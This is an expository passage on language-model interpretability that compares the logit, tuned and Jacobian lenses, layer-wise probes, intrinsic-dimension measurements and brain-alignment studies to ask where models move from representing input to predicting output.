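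The scores can also contain information that the list of top tokens doesn't show. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three vision-language models and asked whether a particular object was present. They trained probes on the tuned lens's scores for "yes" and "no" at each layer. The probes recovered much of the information about the image in the full residual stream, including properties not mentioned in the question. Even at the last layer, the scores of the highest-ranked tokens, which are part of the model's output, revealed details such as an object's size and material. A layer whose top tokens are all possible answers can therefore still carry a good deal of information about the input.

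### Following the input and the next word through Gemma

Lys and colleagues used the logit lens to look directly for the change from input to output. They decoded the vector at each position of the Fourier transform passage at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, counting the embedding as layer 0. In layers 0 to 6, most positions decoded to the word the model had just read. In layers 21 to 26, most decoded to the next word or a plausible alternative.

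| Word at the position | Layers that decode to it | Decoded in layers 21 to 26 | Next word in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| musical | 0–20 | instrument | chord |
| chord | 0–9 | into | into |
| into | some of 0–6 | its | the |
| the | 0–10 | various, frequency, frequencies | intensities |
| intensities | some of 0–6 | of | of |
| of | some of 0–6 | various, its, the | its |

The input word disappears and the output word appears at different layers. At "chord", the lens returned "chords" at layer 10, "itself" from layer 11 to layer 17, and "into" only at layer 18. At "into", the layers between the input word and the output word decoded to fragments of program code such as "AddTagHelper". Lys and colleagues treat these intermediate layers, which resemble neither word, as a third regime.

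To go beyond one passage, they took 1,000 random sequences from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. At each layer they counted how often the lens's five highest-scoring tokens included the current token, and how often they included the actual next token. The current token appeared more often than the next token in the early layers, but less often after around layer 17.

This count depends on the model's accuracy as well as on whether a layer has turned to prediction. At "musical", the late layers decode to "instrument", which is clearly a prediction, but the real next word is "chord". Unless "chord" is also in the top five, the position counts as a miss at every layer. At the last layer, the match rate for the next token can't exceed the model's top-five accuracy, so on less predictable text the two curves would tend to cross later, even if the model turned to prediction at the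 same depth.

Lys and colleagues also used two measures that don't depend on a cut-off. One is the cosine similarity between the layer's vector and the embeddings of the current and next tokens, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The other places the layer's vector on the line between the two embeddings. If *e*<sub>in</sub> is the embedding of the current token and *e*<sub>out</sub> that of the next token, the position on the line is

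$$s(h_l) = \frac{(h_l - e_{\mathrm{in}})\cdot(e_{\mathrm{out}} - e_{\mathrm{in}})}{\lVert e_{\mathrm{out}} - e_{\mathrm{in}}\rVert^2}$$

This gives 0 at the current token and 1 at the next. A value of 0.5 can come from an equal mixture of the two embeddings or, if they have the same length, from any vector at right angles to both. The projection alone therefore can't distinguish a layer that holds both words from one that holds neither, so the cosine similarities are needed as well.

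These three measures broadly agreed in Gemma-2-2B. In Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, the vectors also changed from resembling the input token to resembling the output token, though at different depths, so the pattern is probably not peculiar to Gemma. However, all three measures compare vectors with token embeddings, so they could all miss the same things.

Tokens shift at different depths, so layer 17 is only a summary of many positions. Intervening there would be too early for some tokens and too late for others.

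Lys and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to reduce the leftover input. They trained GPT-2-style models with 12 layers and about 150 million parameters, and scaled down the residual stream at one layer by a factor α:

$$h_{l+1} = \alpha h_l + F_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l))$$

Scaling it down at the first layer, where the stream is just the embedding, consistently reduced prediction error on held-out text. In another version, the model learned during training where to apply the scaling, which turned out to be the last layer. Accuracy on four text datasets rose by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points over an unmodified model. The gains fit the idea that leftover input interferes slightly with prediction. But the scaling helped at the first and last layers, so this experiment does not confirm a boundary about two thirds of the way through the network.

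### Why GPT-2 and Gemma give different pictures

In a 2020 investigation, the input seemed to disappear from GPT-2 after one layer. In a 2026 investigation that differed in several ways, it stayed readable in Gemma for at least six layers at most positions.

| | GPT-2, 2020 | Gemma-2-2B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 48 | 26 |
| Embedding and unembedding | One shared table | One shared table |
| Text | A few passages | One passage, and averages over 1,000 sequences |
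| Main measures | KL divergence and rank | Top-five match, cosine similarity, projection |
| Reference point for the output | The model's own final prediction | The actual next token |

Part of the contrast comes from the measures. KL divergence from the output exaggerated the first-layer jump in GPT-2, as acknowledged in the addendum. The top-five count has the opposite weakness, because it counts an input token at rank 300 as lost, although that rank is within the top 1% of GPT-2's vocabulary. Neither measure alone would have shown both that the input token fell sharply in rank and that a trace of it remained.

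But the measures don't explain everything, because models also differ in how long they keep the input in a form that the unembedding can decode. An input token that falls to a rank in the hundreds after one layer has clearly behaved differently from one that stays at the top for seven or more. Belrose and colleagues also applied the same logit lens that had worked well on GPT-2 to BLOOM and OPT 125M, and found the input token at the top through more than half the layers.

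GPT-2's first layer may re-encode the input instead of discarding it. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of one attention head in the smallest GPT-2, reports that when later components need the input token's identity, the first MLP's output often matters more than the embedding. The study therefore defines an "effective embedding" that includes this MLP and depends only on the input token. If the larger GPT-2 works in the same way, its later layers can still identify "plasma" from directions that the unembedding doesn't associate with that word, so the logit lens would miss input information that the model still carries. This explanation fits the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that the input almost surely remains recoverable at every layer.

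Sharing one table between input and output may encourage this kind of re-encoding. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of OLMo-1B, one with a shared table and one with separate tables. After a linear alignment, token vectors in the shared table had an average cosine similarity of 0.719 with the separate output table and 0.525 with the separate input table. During the first 1,000 training steps of a model with a shared table, about 70% of the training signal to the table came from its output role. Training therefore shapes a shared table mainly for producing words, and the first layer may have to convert its vectors into a form more useful for processing the input.

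The same study found that a tuned lens at the input layer was about 9.2 bits from the final prediction in the shared-table model, compared with 7.0 in the other version. The two versions had different training data, and there was only one run of each, so the table may not account for the whole gap. Sharing can't by itself explain why the input disappears so early in GPT-2, because Gemma shares its table too.

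The result also depends on what counts as the output. nostalgebraist compared each layer with the model's own final prediction, so a layer could match it even when the model was wrong. Lys and colleagues used the real next word, which the model may never predict. The model's own prediction is the better reference for finding where a network begins to determine its output, because a wrong answer is still an output. The real next word is more useful for finding when the network reaches the correct continuation.

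These results are harder to compare with those from a model that has separate input and output tables. In the OLMo version with separate tables, Lopardo and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.012 between a token's input vector and its output vector before any alignment. A logit lens, which uses the output table, could therefore fail to find the input word "chord" even at layer 0, where the vector contains only the embedding of that word. An investigator can avoid this by comparing each layer with the input table to look for the current word, and with the output table to look for the next one.

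## The middle layers that match neither input nor output

In the Fourier transform passage, some of Gemma's layers decoded to neither the current word nor the next one. These layers may use coordinates that the unembedding doesn't fit, in which case the logit lens returns noise. Or they may hold information other than the current or next token. In the second case, the network would have three regions rather than two, and no single layer where it switches from recognising its input to determining its output.

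### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a lens for reading such layers in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which appeared in July 2026. The logit lens shows which tokens a vector already points towards. The Jacobian lens shows which tokens the model would become more likely to produce, at this position or a later one, if the vector changed slightly. For each layer *l*, the procedure is:

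1. Run the model on a prompt and save the residual stream at every layer and position.
2. Take the vector at position *t*, and calculate how a tiny change in each of its numbers would change each number in the last layer's vector at position *t* and at every later position *t′*. For each *t′*, these derivatives form a square matrix, called the Jacobian.
3. Average the matrices over all such pairs of positions, and then over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, sampled from text like the model's pretraining data.
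4. To read a vector, multiply it by the averaged matrix, then normalise the result and apply the unembedding.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 give the matrix *J<sub>l</sub>*, and step 4 gives the reading:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\mathrm{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]$$

$$\mathrm{JacobianLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{Norm}(J_l h_l)\,W_U$$

If *J<sub>l</sub>* is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. The tuned lens learns its matrices from the model's final predictions, whereas *J<sub>l</sub>* measures the average effect of changing the vector. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which produced most of the results, the derivatives are taken only up to the next-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes made the readings noisier.

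Averaging over prompts separates a word the model is disposed to output from one it is about to output. Suppose that one direction in the residual stream represents France. The table uses invented numbers to show how much the scores of four words rise in four prompts when this direction is strengthened.

| What the prompt calls for | "France" | "Paris" | "French" | "Europe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
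| The capital | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| The language | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| The continent | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The country's name | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.225 |

A Jacobian from the first prompt alone would give the direction the label "Paris", which the model is about to output on that prompt. The average Jacobian gives the label "France" instead, because averaging weakens the effects that differ between prompts but preserves the tendency to output the country's name.

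Including later positions also matters. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains why in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of invited responses. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" at the word "Jordan". The next word is unlikely to be "basketball", but the model may use that information at a later position. Nanda notes that in the original study's comparisons, versions of the lens restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens.

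### Counting to five

Given the prompt "Count to five and introspect deeply", Sonnet 4.5 simply counts to five. In roughly the first third of the layers, the Jacobian lens returns mostly uninterpretable tokens. In the middle layers, its readings reflect the counting task and its progress, with tokens such as "halfway" and "done", while "thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness" also rank near the top. In the last few layers, the readings change to the token the model produces next.

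The words about introspection could echo the instruction. "Halfway" and "done" are better evidence for a separate middle region because they appear in neither the prompt nor the output, so the model had to derive them from how far the count had progressed.

In another test, Gurnee and colleagues told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook", the lens's top token was "orange" across a range of layers, and the lens returned the actual next token, "edly", only in the final layers. When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 instead, the readings at "ook" went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" before switching to the next token. Words like these almost never appeared without an instruction, although just mentioning a concept in the prompt often had nearly the same effect as asking the model to think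 about it.

The model also uses some of what the lens finds. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Exchanging the vector's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions changed the answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the intended answer for 70% of 50 similar prompts in Sonnet 4.5. They took effect about 17 points earlier, on a depth scale from 0 to 100, than swaps of the answer itself. This would be expected if the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number of legs.

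### Where the three bands begin and end

Gurnee and colleagues place the middle band of Sonnet 4.5 between about 38 and 92 on that scale. They call the layers before it "sensory", the band the "workspace", and the last few layers "motor". The terms come from a neuroscience theory in which specialised parts of the brain share information through a common workspace.

To find the bands, they first compared the lens at different layers. The lens gives every token a direction at every layer. For each layer, a matrix *K* records how similar the directions of each pair of tokens are. Centred kernel alignment then compares the matrices of two layers, after centring them:

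$$\mathrm{CKA}(K, K') = \frac{\langle K, K' \rangle}{\lVert K \rVert\,\lVert K' \rVert}$$

A value of 1 means that the tokens have the same arrangement at both layers, even if one arrangement is a rotated copy of the other. The layers fell into three blocks: roughly the first third, a long middle and a small group at the end.

Another statistic, excess kurtosis, measures whether a few tokens stand out in a reading. If *s<sub>v</sub>* is the score of token *v*, and the *V* scores have mean *s̄* and standard deviation σ, it is

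$$\kappa = \frac{1}{V}\sum_v \left(\frac{s_v - \bar{s}}{\sigma}\right)^4 - 3$$

Scores that follow a bell curve give a value near zero, and a few unusually high scores give a large one. This and three other statistics changed at about the same depths as the blocks:

| Measure | Before about 38 | About 38 to 92 | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the top lens tokens include the model's next token | Near zero in most layers | Rises slowly | Rises steeply |
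| Excess kurtosis | Near zero | High | Falls |
| How often nearby positions share a top token | Near chance | Well above chance | Falls towards chance |
| Share of the residual stream's dimensions that the token directions span | Small | Large | Rises further |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because all four statistics and the blocks depend on the same matrices *J<sub>l</sub>*, so a fault in the early matrices could affect every row of the table. The limits are also approximate. Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers, about four points apart, with only two beyond 92. They acknowledge that this sampling makes the changes look sharper than they are, and that they have no principled definition of the difference between workspace and motor representations.

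#### A test without the lens

To check the lower limit independently, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model ambiguous inputs. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a mixture of the embeddings of two countries, *A* and *B*:

$$e(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\, e_A$$

The experiment used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and increased α from 0 to 1. At each layer, it measured where the resulting vector lay on the line between the vectors for pure *B* and pure *A*. In the early layers, this position moved roughly in proportion to α. From about layer 38, it stayed near one end or the other and switched between them abruptly.

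Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, objected in a draft reply for the external commentary that the study did not establish this kind of all-or-nothing change. After Gurnee and colleagues added the test, Dehaene and Naccache accepted that the early layers represent the ambiguity and the later ones quickly settle on one possibility. They also suggest that depth in a transformer could play the role that time plays in the brain, because successive layers carry out successive steps of a computation.

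The test supports a change near layer 38, but the change isn't sudden. The range of α over which the vector moved from 10% to 90% of the way along the line shrank mainly between layers 21 and 42, which span about a fifth of the network. A simpler interpretation is that settling on one country may only show that the model has finished recognising the word. That would mark the end of the input side without showing that a separate region follows it.

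#### Differences within the middle band

Different middle layers do different things. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens ranked 21 first at about layer 71, then 42 about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. Activation patching showed that the intermediate results affected the answer at the same depths.

The later part of the band also seems to contribute directly to the output. Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that implied something without naming it, such as a description of a trip with croissants and the Louvre, which implied France. They asked the model either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing the "France" direction from layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions. Removing it from layers 38 to 54 had little effect when the model was asked to name the country,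 but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked to name a different one. By this measure, some of the processing that determines the output begins well before layer 92.

The lens also misses much of what is in these layers. About 25 token directions are active at once, and together they account for at most 10% of the variance in the residual stream. Many of the sparse autoencoder features outside this portion track syntax or formatting. When the experimenters swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model was answering questions about a Spanish passage, it said the passage was in French, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Some information therefore reaches the output without depending on the concepts the lens finds. The middle region is better understood as a set of directions within the middle layers than as a stage that all information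 must pass through. Some features also score low as both input and output features.

### Concept space in Llama 2

The idea of three regions is older than the Jacobian lens. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 2, a family of models from Meta trained mostly on English text. They gave the models non-English prompts and followed the vector at the last position through the layers. It started far from the embeddings of the output tokens. In the middle layers, it already decoded to a correct next word, but the English version scored higher than the one in the prompt's language. In the last layers, it moved to a region specific to the prompt's language. Wendler and colleagues called the three phases input space, concept space and output space.

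This concept space differs from the middle band in Claude, where "spider" is only a step towards the answer 8. The middle layers of Llama 2 held the meaning of the answer, so the model had largely determined what to say, though not which word to use. An investigator would therefore place concept space on the output side only if they were looking for the answer's meaning rather than its exact token.

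*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) extends this work from single words to longer generated text. It finds that models make decisions about meaning in a representation space close to English, whatever the language of the input or output. Mixing the representations of the same fact in two languages kept the answer correct and changed only its language. But words with little meaning of their own did not pass through English, so not every token goes through the same three phases.

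English isn't essential to the middle region either. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) identified the language of the logit lens's ten highest-scoring tokens at each layer. When the questions were in Chinese, English dominated the middle and upper layers of Llama 2, but BLOOM, which was trained on more multilingual data, had a mixture of languages there. Each model's mixture was similar whatever the language of the question.

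Lists of top tokens may exaggerate the role of English. Nanda suggests that English tokens may have longer unembedding vectors, which would put them at the top more often. An intervention by Gurnee and colleagues is less open to this objection. They asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of "small", and swapped the directions for the English words "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer". The model's answer changed from the Chinese word for "big" to the one for "long".

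### Similar layers and repeated layers

The blog post *Do LLMs Break the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?* looks for three regions without using a lens. It ran 64 sentences, one on each of eight topics in each of eight languages, through four large models from different developers and compared the sentences' vectors at every layer. The sentences grouped by language in the early layers, by topic in the middle layers, and by language again in the last layers. In the middle layers, a sentence about photosynthesis in Hindi was more like one about photosynthesis in Japanese than one about cooking in Hindi.

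The author concludes that language identity almost vanishes in the middle. The overall figures for one of the models, Qwen3.5-27B, suggest a smaller change. After centring, sentences that shared only a topic had an average cosine similarity of 0.902, sentences that shared only a language 0.891, and sentences that shared neither 0.829. Sharing a topic therefore raised similarity by 0.073, and sharing a language raised it by 0.062. These are averages, so language may matter less than this in the middle layers, but they don't support a complete separation of meaning from language.

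The middle region also began and ended earlier in Qwen3.5-27B than in Claude Sonnet 4.5. It ran from about layer 10 to layer 45 of 64 in Qwen, or from 0.16 to 0.70 in relative depth, compared with 0.38 to 0.92 in Sonnet 4.5. Some of the gap probably comes from the different measures rather than the different models. The sentence comparison detects a preference for one language, which can appear well before the model settles on the word that the Jacobian lens detects.

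Relative depth may be a poor guide here. The author estimates that all four models need about 15 layers to get from the middle region back to text. If that number is fixed, the last region begins at a relative depth of 0.58 in GPT-OSS-120B, which has 36 layers, and at 0.84 in GLM-4.7, which has 92.

Nanda and two collaborators repeated the layer comparison with a Jacobian lens on a related model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and found that the blocks were less distinct. The middle looked like two or three overlapping bands, for a total of four or five bands in the whole network. So a network may have a region between its input and output sides without dividing into exactly three regions.

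Repeating layers gives more direct evidence that the middle differs from both ends. The blogger had earlier duplicated a block of middle layers in Qwen2-72B, so that the residual stream passed through them twice. Without further training, the modified model reached first place on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Duplicating early or late layers broke the model.

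The author argues that a block of middle layers can work on its own output because it receives and produces vectors in much the same format. Early layers convert tokens into this format and late layers prepare vectors for output, so neither group can usefully process vectors it has already converted. The experiment shows that the formats are compatible, but it doesn't show what the middle layers represent, since a long series of layers that each slightly improved a prediction might tolerate repetition just as well.

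### What the lens can miss

The Jacobian lens can show only concepts that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary. In Claude, "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, "blackmail" as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", and Nanda's group found these in the middle layers when the model read ambiguous sentences, where a lens limited to English words could have missed them.

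The lens is also a linear approximation, so it describes only the effect of very small changes. For example, a later neuron might output max(0, *x* − 1), where *x* is the strength of a concept. At *x* = 0.5 the derivative is zero, so the lens shows no effect, although increasing *x* to 2 would activate the neuron. Nanda sees an advantage in small changes, because they don't set off further computation. This makes the lens more likely to show what the vector already contains than what the model would later infer from it.

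Averaging may be a particular problem in early layers, because more computation follows them and the context has more opportunities to change a direction's effect. If strengthening a direction raises a word's score by 1 in half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, the average effect is zero, even though the direction matters in every prompt. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the early layers contain nothing that the model could put into words, or contain something that the lens fails to read.

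At least some of the noise seems to come from the lens. *R-lens: making J-lens more faithful on early layers* uses layer-wise relevance propagation to change how derivatives pass backwards through the network. It reports clearer readings in early layers and relevant concepts that the original lens missed. If readable concepts are present before layer 38, the middle region may not begin at the depth where the original lens starts to work.

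The lens may also fail on an entire model. In *J-lens: a failed replication on GPT-2*, it ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested. The answer started at rank 11,184 and reached single digits only at the last of these layers. Gurnee and colleagues also found the lens worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token through most of Claude, so this result alone isn't a fair test of whether it finds intermediate concepts. But on GPT-2 it also did worse on a task where, according to the post, the theory behind the lens predicts an advantage.

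Too little data is an unlikely cause. The replication got almost the same results with 30 text sequences as with 150, and in Sonnet 4.5 the lens found more intermediate concepts than the logit lens with as few as 10 prompts. GPT-2 is a much smaller and older model, and it may have no comparable middle region. Nanda's group tested for intermediate concepts in Qwen 3.6 27B. Their tests worked for multilingual prompts but failed for arithmetic and poetry, possibly because of errors in their set-up or because the model was weaker.

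## What probes and dimension measurements find in each layer

A lens describes a layer only in tokens from the model's vocabulary, so it helps little with properties such as whether a sentence is grammatical. Investigators can train a probe to detect any property they can label. Alain and Bengio proposed probes in 2016 to follow how a network's solution develops from layer to layer. When a probe predicts the same labels as the network, its accuracy usually starts low and rises through the layers until it roughly matches the network's own, as *Size Matters* (2021) describes. In a language model, a probe for a property of the input is often most accurate in the middle layers and less accurate at the end.

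### Running a probe at every layer

A layer-by-layer probe study has six steps:

1. Collect examples and label them. To study grammar, for instance, take several thousand sentences and swap two neighbouring words in half of them.
2. Run the model without changing its weights, and save the residual stream at one position in each example, after every layer. The last token is the usual choice, because only that position can receive information from the whole text.
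3. Set some examples aside for testing, and train a separate classifier for each layer on the rest.
4. Measure each classifier's accuracy on the test examples, and repeat with different splits.
5. Do all of this again with the labels shuffled.
6. Plot accuracy against relative depth, with the shuffled result as a baseline.

For a yes-or-no property, the classifier is usually a logistic regression:

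$$p_l = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_l\cdot h_l + b_l)}}$$

Here *p<sub>l</sub>* is the estimated probability that the property is present, and training sets the vector *w<sub>l</sub>* and the number *b<sub>l</sub>*. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) trains such probes on 70% of the examples, tests them on the other 30%, and averages the results over five random seeds. Closely related examples should be kept together in either the training set or the test set. For example, *Causal Tongue-Tie* pairs each question about cause and effect with the same question reversed, and keeps both in the same set.

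Shuffled labels have no connection with the text, so a probe trained on them should score at chance. If it scores higher, something else in the set-up is raising its score. But this check can miss memorisation. A probe that labels words as nouns or verbs could memorise that "chord" is a noun, then label it correctly in the test examples because the word also appeared in training. Researchers therefore also use control tasks, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes as giving random labels to words. Each word keeps its label wherever it appears, so a probe that does well on the control task must be memorising words.

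Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, built the baseline into their score. They probed ten models for 58 properties of words, such as how common, concrete or emotionally positive a word is. These properties are numerical values rather than yes-or-no labels, so the probes were linear regressions, scored by *R*² (1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse). They then subtracted the result for shuffled values:

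$$R^2_{\mathrm{selectivity}} = R^2_{\mathrm{real}} - R^2_{\mathrm{shuffled}}$$

Subtracting the *R*² for shuffled values can move the peak, because that *R*² ranged from −0.58 to −0.01. If two layers both have a real *R*² of 0.50, but shuffled *R*²s of −0.40 and −0.05, their selectivities are 0.90 and 0.55. The first layer scores higher only because its probe did worse on the shuffled values. In the five encoder models, which read text in both directions, the last fifth of the layers contained 7% of the best layers by selectivity but 30% by plain *R*², so a careful study reports both measures.

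### What the peak of a probe curve shows

The peak is the layer where a probe, a simple classifier, can predict the property most accurately. Its location can easily be an accident of sampling. If a probe scores 91%, 92% and 91% at three neighbouring layers on 1,000 test examples, each score has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, so there is no good reason to prefer the middle layer.

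Flat curves are common. When Tikhomirova and Wulff placed each word in a sentence, selectivity stayed at 80–90% of its maximum through large parts of the network. When they gave the model the word alone, the curves were more uneven and peaked later. The choice of input changed the apparent location about as much as the choice of model did. To avoid relying on a single best layer, they also calculated a centre of mass:

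$$\mathrm{centre} = \frac{\sum_l (l/L)\,\Delta_l}{\sum_l \Delta_l}$$

Here *l*/*L* is relative depth, and Δ<sub>*l*</sub> is the selectivity at layer *l* minus the lowest selectivity at any layer. By this measure, the properties appeared in broadly the same order across models, with word frequency early and concreteness and emotional tone later.

Tikhomirova and Wulff never found the highest selectivity in the final layer. In the five decoder-only models, fewer than 1% of the best layers were in the last fifth of the network. This would be expected if late layers replace a description of the word with a prediction of what follows, but the description may instead remain in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

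A peak in probe accuracy also doesn't show where the model computes a property. Attention may have copied the property from another position, or an earlier layer may have held it in a form that was harder for the probe to read. The layer where a probe works best is a good place to put a monitor, but it is weak evidence of where the model turns from recognising its input to determining its output.

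### Intrinsic dimension

A second kind of measurement needs no labels. The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of coordinates needed to describe it locally. Locating a point in a room takes three coordinates, but if all the points lie on a coiled wire, the distance along the wire is enough. Similarly, vectors of 4,096 numbers may lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions.

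Researchers estimate this number from the distances between neighbouring points. In *d* dimensions, the number of points within a distance *r* grows in proportion to *r<sup>d</sup>*, provided that they are evenly spread. If *r<sub>k</sub>* is the distance from a point to its *k*-th nearest neighbour, then approximately

$$\frac{r_{2k}}{r_k} \approx 2^{1/d}, \qquad d \approx \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(r_{2k}/r_k)}$$

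On a line, the distance from a point has to double to include twice as many neighbours, but in ten dimensions it has to increase by only about 7%. The estimator called GRIDE fits the dimension *d* to these distance ratios across all the points.

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, measured the intrinsic dimension of representations in five 32-layer models, using the last token of 20-token passages from three text collections. The dimension was in the tens at most layers and peaked in the middle of the network. In four models, the peak began at about layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, a relative depth of roughly 0.2 to 0.6. In OPT-6.7B, it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23.

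The peak depends on learning. Untrained models had none, and in Pythia it grew and sharpened during training. When the researchers shuffled the words of the text, the dimension stayed low throughout. They also trained probes at every layer, and the results changed around the peak:

| What the probe had to report | Accuracy across the layers |
|---|---|
| The length of the sentence | Falls sharply from about the start of the peak |
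| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | Falls after the first few layers, then partly recovers after the peak |
| Whether two neighbouring words are swapped | Reaches or approaches its maximum within the peak |
| Whether two clauses are in the wrong order | Reaches or approaches its maximum within the peak |
| Whether a random word has replaced a noun or verb | Reaches or approaches its maximum within the peak |

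The peak therefore roughly separates layers that do poorly on the syntactic and semantic tasks from layers that do fairly well. In OPT, both the peak and the changes in accuracy came later, which strengthens the case. These probes were small non-linear networks, which can extract information that a linear probe would miss. But the accuracy of linear probes for sentiment and toxic language also levelled off within the peak, and probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at chance.

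Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model first analyses its input and then uses the result to refine a prediction. The partial recovery in reading individual words fits this, since the model needs specific words again when it prepares its output. They also found that models whose peak began earlier predicted text better, with a correlation of 0.65 between the start of the peak and prediction error. But the correlation is based on 15 combinations of model and text, in which each of five models appears three times.

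Experiments with more controlled sentences support the link with grammar. In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found the peak in six models, three of them new. They compared chains of clauses joined by "and" with otherwise identical chains joined by "that", in which each clause sits inside the previous one. Both kinds of sentence had the same dimension in the early layers. In most models, the dimension of the nested sentences rose above that of the others at or just before the peak and stayed higher in later layers.

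Results differ for transformers trained on proteins and images. In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) also found an early peak in dimension, but the layers most informative about an image's class or a protein's family came after it, where the dimension was low. The difference may come partly from their method, since they averaged the vectors over all positions and judged each layer by whether neighbouring points shared a label. Either way, a peak in dimension isn't enough to identify the layer with the most meaning.

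#### Is it really a dimension?

Schulte and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the estimates can't be tracking the true dimension. Nearly all network layers are Lipschitz functions, which means they can increase the distance between two points by at most some fixed factor. Such a function can bend, stretch or flatten a sheet, but can't turn it into a solid block. The true dimension therefore can't rise from one layer to the next, yet the estimates rise. The mismatch is even plainer in language models, because there are only finitely many 20-token texts, so their representations at every layer form a finite set of points, which has dimension zero.

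The rise is still a real change in the distances between neighbours, but "dimension" is a misleading name for it. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, show that the measured dimension depends strongly on the sample. In Qwen3-8B, nouns appeared to have a higher dimension than prepositions, but the order reversed when both samples had the same number of distinct words and the same number of examples per word.

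The reason is that vectors for the same word cluster together. With *N* examples spread evenly over *n* words, each word has *N*/*n* examples. If the estimator looks no further than this many neighbours, it measures how one word varies with context. If it looks further, it begins to measure how different words are arranged. The change comes at

$$n = \frac{N}{k}$$

where *k* is now the rank of the furthest neighbour used. With 10,000 examples and *k* = 100, it comes at 100 different words. The central peak appeared on both sides of this point, so it is probably not an artefact. A second, sharper peak near the end appeared only around the change, and Osman and colleagues attribute it to the estimator. This is a reason for caution about the smaller late peak that Cheng and colleagues saw in all five models.

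They also checked how many of the nearest neighbours of a noun's vector came from the same noun in other contexts. In the early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B, almost all of them did. By the final layers, in the most varied samples, the share had fallen to between 0.2 and 0.4, which is still far above chance. The vectors are therefore organised mainly by the word just read until late in the network, and less so at the end. Unlike the logit lens, this measure doesn't use the unembedding, so it is more independent evidence that the input word loses influence in the late layers.

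### Comparing layers with brain activity

Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, compared language model layers with brain recordings from three people who had each listened to about 20 hours of podcasts. The recordings were functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans, which track changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity. For each layer, the researchers trained a linear model to predict the scans from the activations that the same words produced in the language model. Across the layers of three OPT models, intrinsic dimension, adjusted for model width, correlated with prediction accuracy at 0.85.

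In OPT-1.3B, layer 17 matched brain activity best, and a tuned lens's error in predicting the next word began to fall sharply at the same layer. Cheng and Antonello interpret this as a change from building up an abstract description of the text to predicting its continuation. The sharp fall is notable because a tuned lens tends to find predictions early, which should make such a change look more gradual. In Pythia the change was more gradual. A match with brain activity shows only that the model and the brain contain related information, and the study covered only two model families.

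In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) extended the work to six language models and three speech models, and added recordings from electrodes placed on the brains of nine people. Across all the models, the correlation between dimension and brain prediction was 0.72 for fMRI and 0.43 for the electrodes. It was stronger in language models (0.88 for fMRI and 0.83 for the electrodes) than in speech models (0.40 and 0.29). The smaller WavLM, a speech model, showed no clear relation because it mainly matched brain areas that process the sound itself.

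This study also tested whether brains and language models resemble each other because both predict the next word. If so, the layers that predict the next word best should match the brain best. Next-word prediction kept improving up to the last layer of every language model, but the match with the brain peaked between 40% and 70% of the way through. For fMRI, adding a layer's next-word error to its dimension did not help predict how well the layer matched the brain.

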